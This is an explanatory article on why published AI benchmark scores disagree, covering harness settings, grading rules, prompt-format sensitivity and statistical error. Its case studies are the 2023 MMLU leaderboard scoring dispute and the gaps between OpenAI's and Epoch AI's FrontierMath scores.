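# When capability benchmarks disagree about whether an AI milestone has been reached

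## What a benchmark score consists of and what counts as a milestone

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix, or requests from a simulated customer, and the score is usually the percentage that an AI system gets right. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and independent groups run many of the same benchmarks. Forecasters, companies and regulators use the scores to judge milestones, which are claims that an AI system has reached a stated level of ability, usually tied to a threshold score.

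Organisations that test the same model on the same benchmark often publish different scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. It found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps are probably due to chance, since the threshold did not account for how many questions a benchmark has. The causes are hard to trace because 96.5% of the model and benchmark combinations lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.

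### From one question to a published score

The GPQA Diamond benchmark has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, used it in a newsletter post to explain the steps between a question and a score.

A benchmark's developers write its questions and answer key and may later revise either, so one name can cover several versions. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced an academic test of 3,000 questions, while Epoch AI describes the same benchmark as having 2,500. Whoever runs the test can also leave out questions. When OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure.

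Next, the question goes to the model through an evaluation harness, the software that sends out the tasks, collects the answers and computes the score. The harness's programmers choose the prompt format, meaning the instructions, the layout of the options and any worked examples. They also set default sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Epoch AI compared four public harnesses for GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Many evaluators override these default prompts and settings.

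A multiple-choice question needs nothing more. For a longer task, such as repairing a program, the evaluator also picks a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points.

The evaluator also decides how much computation the model may use. The simplest limit is a cap on the length of the answer, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the benchmark GSM8K and changed only this cap. At 8 tokens the model scored 0.08%, because every answer broke off before the result. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, and at 1,024 tokens 93.18%. In a second sweep, raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens brought no gain.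 A cap therefore distorts a score only when it cuts answers short, but the cap needed to avoid this varies widely. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer need far more tokens, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs over 32,000 for GPQA Diamond.

Once the model has replied, a grader checks whether the answer is correct. On GPQA Diamond, the grader is normally a short program that searches the reply for a letter in a prescribed form. A reply in the wrong format gets no points, which is why Epoch AI's benchmarking hub lists an average of 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat, below the 25% that random guessing would earn. Verma isolated the effect of grading by scoring the same stored set of GSM8K answers in three ways. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and accepting only a number after a prescribed marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases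 such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, since it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Software benchmarks instead use unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Some benchmarks with free-form answers use a second language model as the grader.

Finally, the evaluator averages the scores over questions and sometimes over repeated runs, so the result depends on the mix of tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks in five domains. Claude Opus 5 came first overall with 66.50%, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 65.36%. But GPT-5.4 led on travel bookings by 68.12% to 49.95%, so a benchmark with enough additional bookings would have ranked it first.

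### The service that runs the model

Evaluators only partly control the connection between the harness and the model. A developer usually offers its model through its own programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests. If the model's weights are public, other companies can host it too, and the evaluator must pick a provider.

Epoch AI measured how much the choice of provider affects scores by running several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. The provider made a difference for every model. Scores varied most for GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, which scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's news report on the experiment, *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

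The causes were mostly mundane. Some providers rejected requests that arrived too quickly, and others returned empty or truncated answers or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. In one case the reasoning effort setting never reached the provider, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. It normally clears such errors before reporting a score on its public leaderboard, so a careful evaluator would publish a narrower spread than this experiment did. Even so, providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which matters because evaluators most want a score in the first days after a release.

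The interface can affect a score even when the provider does not change. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its Responses interface over the older standard one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a benchmark of conversations with simulated customers. The inference engine, the software beneath the interface that loads a model and generates its text, can also affect a score. Verma reports that in the experiments of *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), one model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five engines.

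### The four parts of a milestone claim

Because so many choices affect a benchmark score, nobody can check a milestone claim unless it specifies the system, the test conditions, the ability, and the threshold. "Model X reached 80%" specifies only the threshold.

It can be unclear which system a score describes, because "Model X" may mean a model or a whole product built around it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, give the example of two models that score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same scaffold, the scores compare the models, at least within that scaffold. But if each team built and tuned its own agent, the scores compare two complete agents, and the higher score may be due to a better scaffold.

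The test conditions include the prompt, the tools, the budget, the provider and the number of attempts, and there is no single correct choice for these. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends grading every model's answers in the same way but choosing the rules for producing the answers to suit the purpose. Prompts and settings should stay constant in a like-for-like comparison, but estimating the most a model can do requires elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. Two evaluators could therefore follow this advice and publish different scores for the same model.

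A benchmark's name may not identify the ability it tests. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, to a figure published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, one test in the family. A reader still has to decide whether success on those problems amounts to broader mathematical ability.

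An example of a checkable claim is that the March version of Model X, accessed through its developer's API without tools, correctly answered an average of at least 80% of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions over 16 runs, with one attempt per question in each run. The claim would also need to include a reason for counting that score as graduate-level scientific knowledge.

### Three kinds of disagreement

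When two sources disagree about a milestone, they may have run the same tasks differently. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI obtained an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not tell which ones, because published scores often omit the prompt and temperature. Rerunning the tasks with matched settings can resolve such a dispute. Few developers rerun their rivals' models this way. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, counts eight that reran the comparison models under one setup and 22 that copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports.

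Scores may also differ because the sources used different versions of a benchmark, such as the longer and shorter versions of Humanity's Last Exam. Matching the settings does not fix this. An evaluator who kept the individual answers can rescore them on the questions that both versions share. Without those answers, the two percentages are not directly comparable.

The hardest case is when benchmarks said to measure the same ability disagree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 65.5% to 63.0% on MATH, but Dreadnought leads by 78.0% to 75.3% on MGSM, which consists of school mathematics in many languages. Both results could be right, since a model may be better at hard problems and worse at easy ones in Swahili. Rerunning the benchmarks would not then resolve the disagreement, and somebody would have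 to decide which kind of mathematics the milestone was about. But the results may not really conflict, because by Miller's calculation chance could explain Dreadnought's lead on MGSM, though not Galleon's on MATH.

### How much of a difference is chance

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its authors might have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a system that answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, it is

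√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. A system with this score has reached 80% on these questions, but its success rate on similar questions could easily be 77%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

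Comparing two such scores is even less certain, because both contain error. The standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4 points, so two systems near 80% must score almost 8 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This is why Epoch AI drew no conclusion when different prompts and temperatures moved gpt-oss's score between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond. If both systems answered the same questions, an evaluator can detect smaller differences by comparing their results question by question. If those results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference, which reduces the necessary gap to about 5.5 points.

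The simple formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Using real results on DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 with the simple formula and 1.34 after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage.

Repeated runs average out a model's inconsistency on each question but not the luck of which questions the benchmark includes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, add that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider population of questions like them, a distinction that NIST, the US standards agency, draws in its *New Report* of February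 2026. Estimates for the wider population need wider margins of error, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population.

None of these margins accounts for differences in method. On the 1,319 problems that Verma graded three ways, the standard error for a score of 90% is about 0.8 points, but changing the grading rule moved the score by almost 36 points.

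### One attempt or the best of several

Language models usually give varying answers to the same question, so a score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. The measure pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt, and pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at rebooking a flight. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, about 97%, and its pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%.

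In practice evaluators do not know the true success rate and have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard method: make *n* attempts at each task, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

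The model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. The second figure depends on having a way to identify a correct program among the 100, which here was the benchmark's own unit tests. A user without such tests has to choose a program some other way. An improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct, but only 44.5% when the only attempt counted was the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability.

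Current agents' scores still depend heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every business task. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.93% all 20 times. If a milestone required solving 80% of these tasks, Qwen3.8-27B would reach it if one success in 20 attempts were enough for each task, but no model in the study would reach it on single attempts, where none exceeded 66.50%.

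## MMLU in 2023: one test, three scoring programs, and the effect of prompt format

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, including law, computer science and US history. A team at UC Berkeley developed it, and nearly every language model developer came to report scores on it. In 2023, two published scores for the same model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, differed by almost 15 points. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that Meta's paper gave the model 63.7%, while the leaderboard gave it 48.8%.

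Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran that leaderboard. It ranked LLaMA-65B on MMLU behind Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi that scored 52.7%. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, users argued that Falcon's lead came from a scoring fault and asked Hugging Face to retest the models.

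Chance could not explain the gap, because the standard error of a score near 50% on 14,042 questions is about 0.4 points. The sources also used the same questions. Hugging Face therefore compared three programs that ran MMLU: the Berkeley team's original code, which Meta had adapted for its paper; Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models); and the LM Evaluation Harness, which came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and was used by the leaderboard.

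### How each program marked an answer

All three programs sent the model nearly the same text. It contained five example questions with answers, then the new question, its four options and the word "Answer:". The original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, which the harness left out. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and the harness also put "Choices:" before the options.

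The larger difference was in how the programs determined the model's answer after giving it the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given text. An evaluator can compare the probabilities of a chosen set of answers, or let the model generate text and read the answer from that.

The original code compared the probabilities of four tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable one as the model's answer. It ignored every other token, so a model could earn the point even if it would have written something else.

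HELM compared the token the model generated with the correct letter. If the model's most probable token was a word rather than one of the four letters, the model got no point.

The January 2023 version of the harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of an option's letter and text. It calculated an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. (In practice it added their logarithms, which avoids very small numbers.) Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because their products include more factors below 1. An evaluator could correct for this by dividing the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens.

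### One invented question

Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the correct answer is B, carbon dioxide. After "Answer:", an imaginary model gives the word "The" a probability of 0.30, perhaps because it is about to write a full sentence. Its probabilities for the answer letters are below.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text after the letter | Probability of the whole answer |
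|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| B. Carbon dioxide | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| C. Nitrogen | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| D. Hydrogen | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The original code compares the four letters, and B ranks highest, so the model gets a point. HELM uses the text the model would write, "The", which matches no letter, so the model gets no point. The harness compares the values in the last column, where A ranks highest, so the answer is also marked wrong.

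The length correction would change the harness's mark. If each letter and each word counts as one token, answer A has two tokens and answer B has three. The average log-probability per token is ln(0.120)/2, or about −1.06, for A and ln(0.100)/3, or about −0.77, for B. B now has the higher average, so the model would get the point.

### How the order reversed

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. These are its scores for six of them, in percent:

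| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code and by 6.6 under HELM, but trailed it by 3.9 under the harness. LLaMA-30B also beat Falcon-40B under the original code and HELM and lost to it under the harness. LLaMA-65B would have reached a milestone of 60% on MMLU for an open model under the original code and HELM, but missed it by 11 points under the harness.

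No fixed correction would convert the harness scores into those from the other two programs. Switching from the original code to the harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by almost 15 points and Falcon-40B's by only 3, but raised the scores of the weakest models. GPT-NeoX-20B rose from close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 33.3%.

In contrast, HELM and the original code agreed to within 0.1 points on the two larger LLaMA models. Most likely these models had learned from the five worked examples to reply with a letter, so they rarely replied with a word like "The" instead.

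Unlike Hugging Face, the users in the thread blamed the way the harness split text into tokens where the prompt met the answer, which put the LLaMA models at a disadvantage. Neither account measures how much of the gap came from this fault and how much from comparing whole answers. Volunteers then revised the harness to follow the original code, and a user reported that LLaMA-65B now scored 63.7%. Hugging Face reran the leaderboard's models with the new version.

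### Choosing among the methods

Hugging Face did not declare one method the best. It considered choosing the method with the highest average score, reasoning that this would bring out the most ability. That would have favoured the original code. But the original code restricts the model to four letters, which gives it some help, perhaps too much for weak models. It also needs probabilities that developers of closed models do not always make available.

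The second problem led HELM's team to score its later MMLU leaderboard by the answer letter each model wrote. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang compared the resulting scores of 25 models with those their developers had reported. The two scores were within 2 points of each other for 18 models. HELM's score was more than 2 points lower for the other seven, including GPT-4 (82.4% against a reported 86.4%) and Claude 3 Opus (84.6% against 86.8%). Both models would have passed an 85% threshold only on their developers' figures.

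Even this comparison could not use identical prompts for every model. Claude 3 answered in complete sentences until Mai and Liang added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter", and the Claude 2 interface rejected prompts that were not in Anthropic's format.

Mai and Liang also criticised a comparison in which Google used a more elaborate prompting method for its model Gemini Ultra than for GPT-4. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, which had reasoned in writing before answering, alongside 86.4% for GPT-4, which had been given an ordinary prompt with five examples. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

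### Early experiments on prompt format

The scoring programs in the MMLU dispute differed slightly in their prompts and greatly in how they scored answers. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the prompt format, across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Its rules for producing equivalent prompts changed the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of options. The wording, the worked examples and their order stayed fixed.

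For each task, the researchers drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, the accuracy under the best format minus that under the worst. Testing every format on every question would have taken a lot of computation, so their program, FormatSpread, used half its evaluations to search for the best format and half for the worst, concentrating on formats that looked promising after a few questions. The median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of worked examples. The largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions also showed substantial spreads, and a separate search over 320 formats with GPT-3.5 found a median of 6.4 points.

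Testing models with the same format did not make comparisons fair, because a format that suited one model might not suit another. When one format put either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B ahead by at least 2 points, another format reversed the order, also by at least 2 points, 14% of the time. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so two evaluators could each have reported a sound result and named different winners. These were results on single tasks, however, and some reversals might cancel out in an average over many tasks.

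*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 open models on MMLU, changing the order of the options, the symbols that label them, or the scoring method. Some changes moved a model up to eight places in the ranking. Yi-6B fell from third to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced A, B, C and D, or when the program scored each option without showing the model the others. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B never moved more than two places.

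After they shuffled the answer options, the agreement between the old and new model rankings was 0.564, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means the reverse order, and unrelated rankings average 0.5. This is one of their most striking results, but it is weaker than it looks because the experiment used only about 300 questions from three subjects. Each score had a standard error of nearly 3 points, so some of the models would have changed places by chance. The two leading models, Yi-34B and Llama-2-70B, kept their places.

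*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024), a large study, found that changing the prompt could greatly change models' accuracy and also alter their ranking. By then many researchers regarded sensitivity to prompts as a weakness of language models in general.

### How much of the effect came from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, challenged that view. They wrote 12 prompt templates, used them to test seven models on six benchmarks, and scored the answers in two ways. The first used the traditional rules, which on multiple-choice tests meant comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options. In the second, each model wrote an answer, and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it meant the same as the answer key.

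Under the traditional rules, the small open model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on the science test ARC-Challenge depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the second method, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Because the second method changed both how the models answered and who marked the answers, the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

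On MATH, careful rules worked without a language model as grader: a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave a correlation of 0.96 between templates. This supports the view that rigid matching caused much of the disagreement between templates.

The results on GPQA Diamond are less reassuring. The correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.90, but the second figure includes three stronger commercial models that the first leaves out. For the four open models alone, it rose only to 0.50. Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the questions under all 12 templates. On 48% of those questions, its answers were right under some templates and wrong under others, even with a person marking them. Such changes can cancel out in an average, so a model's total score may be stable even when its individual answers are not.

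### Newer models on GPQA Diamond

Format seems to matter less for a current reasoning model. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss, set to high reasoning effort, scored between 74% and 80% across prompt formats, but repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. The test was too small to rule out an effect of a few points, but an effect as large as the 65-point range for Gemma-2 would have been obvious.

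Epoch AI also compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with those that companies had published for eight models, one from each company. None of the gaps was statistically significant. The widest were for Llama 4 Maverick (69.8% published, 67.0% from Epoch AI) and Mistral Large (48.6% published, 51.3% from Epoch AI). The published figure for Mistral Large came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so for some models a real gap of 4 points or more could have failed to reach significance. Still, the comparison suggests that the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 was unusual.

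Scores that agree statistically can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, so the answer to a forecasting question about reaching 85% would have depended on which source was used. Neither evaluator need have made a mistake, so the remedy here is to specify the source in advance.

### Right every time

A model with a stable average score may not answer a particular question correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

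The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. To pass a family under the strictest measure, a model had to answer all four variants correctly in repeated attempts. The same five models passed an average of 85.8% of families on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. These five would therefore have met a milestone of 95% on simple questions on single attempts, but no model would have met it on the strictest measure.

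Much of this fall of about 11 points follows from the stricter rule rather than from prompt format. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The variants also change more than format. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, they may alter the wording, the objects or the layout, so a model can fail one because it has miscounted a new picture. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image.

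The choice of questions also lowers the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. This makes the exam good at finding weak spots, but its failure rate does not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Requiring consistency can also change which model looks best. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, but second on the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts, with 46.89%.

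### Where format still changes a verdict

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that newer models still have the problem. It altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, without changing the correct answers. For each kind of alteration, it recorded the largest drop in accuracy and averaged it over the benchmarks.

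| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 0.0 points |

The changes in the second column are the most like the differences between evaluation harnesses. In that column, the two commercial models lost less than 2 points and the small open model lost more than 20. Typos lowered all three models' scores, but evaluators would not normally put typos in a benchmark. GPT-5's losses may be larger than in ordinary use, because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. Their finding that a single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases covers only the six open models.

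Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's marks came from the alterations. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(*Y*) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

A model that gets each question either always right or always wrong has no variance within questions. For some models, variance within questions made up as much as half of the total. That share is an upper limit on the effect of the alterations, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate that effect from a model's ordinary inconsistency.

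Changes to the prompt affect rankings most where many models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with several versions of its prompts. The typical effect of the prompt on a model's overall score was only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. But some models moved by up to seven places, because those in the middle were so close together that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale moved them past several others. The prompt may therefore determine whether a model ranks in the top five, even when it doesn't affect whether that model beats a much weaker one.

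The effect of rewording also depends on the task. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words or changing sentence structure left the rankings on MMLU largely intact. On the reading test SQuAD, however, changing sentence structure moved gpt-oss-120b from 14th place to 9th, and replacing words moved GPT-4.1 Nano from 8th to 12th. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy than small ones on MMLU but less on SQuAD.

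For a strong reasoning model on a multiple-choice test, a change of prompt format should alter a verdict only when the score is within a few points of the threshold or a rival's score. The risk is greater for small open models, for scoring programs that compare probabilities, and for models that must answer without reasoning. It is greatest when one party chooses a different prompt for each model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested this on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompts and the others their worst was enough to rank any of the models first, including the one that came last with the default prompts.

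## FrontierMath: the developer's score, the evaluator's score and the corrected answer key

OpenAI and Epoch AI published scores for the model o3 that were 15 points apart on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Prompt format alone rarely changes a strong model's score by more than a few points. Epoch AI later corrected faulty problems, and another model's score on the hardest part of the test roughly doubled.

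Epoch AI built FrontierMath with professional mathematicians and introduced it in November 2024. The first version, documented in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, eventually had 350 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 held 300 problems, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 held 50 at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI published 12 problems as examples and kept the rest private to limit contamination, so its scores cover the other 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4.

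The model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a large whole number or a symbolic expression, and a program compares this with the recorded answer. There is no partial credit, and the chance of guessing correctly is meant to be below 1%. This format avoids the problems with answer letters that affected MMLU, but every point depends on the problem statement and the recorded answer being right.

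### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. Other models solved about 2% at the time. Epoch AI tested the o3 model that OpenAI released the following April and measured about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3* (2025).

Chance cannot explain this gap. OpenAI's score of 25.2% probably came from the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, which would give it a standard error of about 3.2 points. Epoch AI's score of 10% came from 290 problems and has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The 15.2-point gap is about four times that, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

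Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests and could only suggest that the gap might have come from a more powerful internal scaffold, more computation, or the smaller set of problems. The smaller set can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, and OpenAI's set also included the ten public problems from these tiers and o3 solved all ten, o3 would have scored only 39 out of 180, or 22%.

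The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released o3 cheaper to run and more generally useful than the version it demonstrated in December, according to Candid.Technology. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, treats the two as separate models and calls the earlier one o3-preview.

OpenAI's own announcement suggests that computation explains much of the difference. Its chart showed two figures for o3, about 8% and 25%. Eli Lifland, a researcher who helped organise a forecasting survey that included FrontierMath, commented on them under the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* on the prediction market site Manifold. He guessed that the lower figure came from single attempts costing a few dollars each and the higher one from far more computation. If so, OpenAI's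 8% and Epoch AI's 10% both describe what o3 could do in one ordinary attempt, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance.

Epoch AI's figure for o3 also rose, and its review of the survey puts its highest score for the model at about 18.7%. The 6.5-point gap from OpenAI's figure is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The higher score may reflect a different reasoning setting or a larger token budget. Epoch AI's scaffold at first stopped a model after 100,000 tokens, but in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold because models were reaching it increasingly often. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the new limit raised GPT-5's score modestly, from 25% to 29%.

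The choice of score could change how o3 compares with people. In a competition described in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, human teams solved 19% of the problems on average, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's score would put o3 above the average team, and Epoch AI's first score would put it well below. But the competition used a small, unrepresentative selection of problems, so a sound comparison would require testing o3 on the same ones.

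### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problem statements, and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

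In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, The Decoder reported.

Training on the solutions would not easily explain the gap between the two o3 scores, because the released model would probably have retained those solutions when Epoch AI tested it. Access to the problems could have contributed to the gap in another way, since a company that can see them can tune its scaffold to suit them. That would raise the company's own score without changing Epoch AI's.

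Epoch AI later compared scores on problems that OpenAI could and could not see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1 to 3, where Epoch AI held back the solutions to 53 of the 290 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems and 52% of the others. But in Tier 4 it solved 55% of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see and 25% of the 28 that it could. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had also scored higher on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see, solving 50% of them and 18% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

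These results are evidence against a large benefit from access, at least for the later models, but they don't rule out a moderate one. With only 53 held-out problems, the standard error of the difference in Tiers 1 to 3 is about 7.5 points, so a real advantage of 10 points would usually not be statistically significant.

### Whether 32% counted as more than 30%

OpenAI's next claim led to a dispute among forecasters. In January 2025 it released a smaller model, o3-mini, and reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a prompt to use a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11% from the same model with its own scaffold. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compared the two results and found that they also differed in how scores varied across tiers. OpenAI reported over 28% on Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time, almost as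 high as its overall score. Epoch AI, testing o3-mini at medium effort, found a much higher success rate on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Glazer replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users could.

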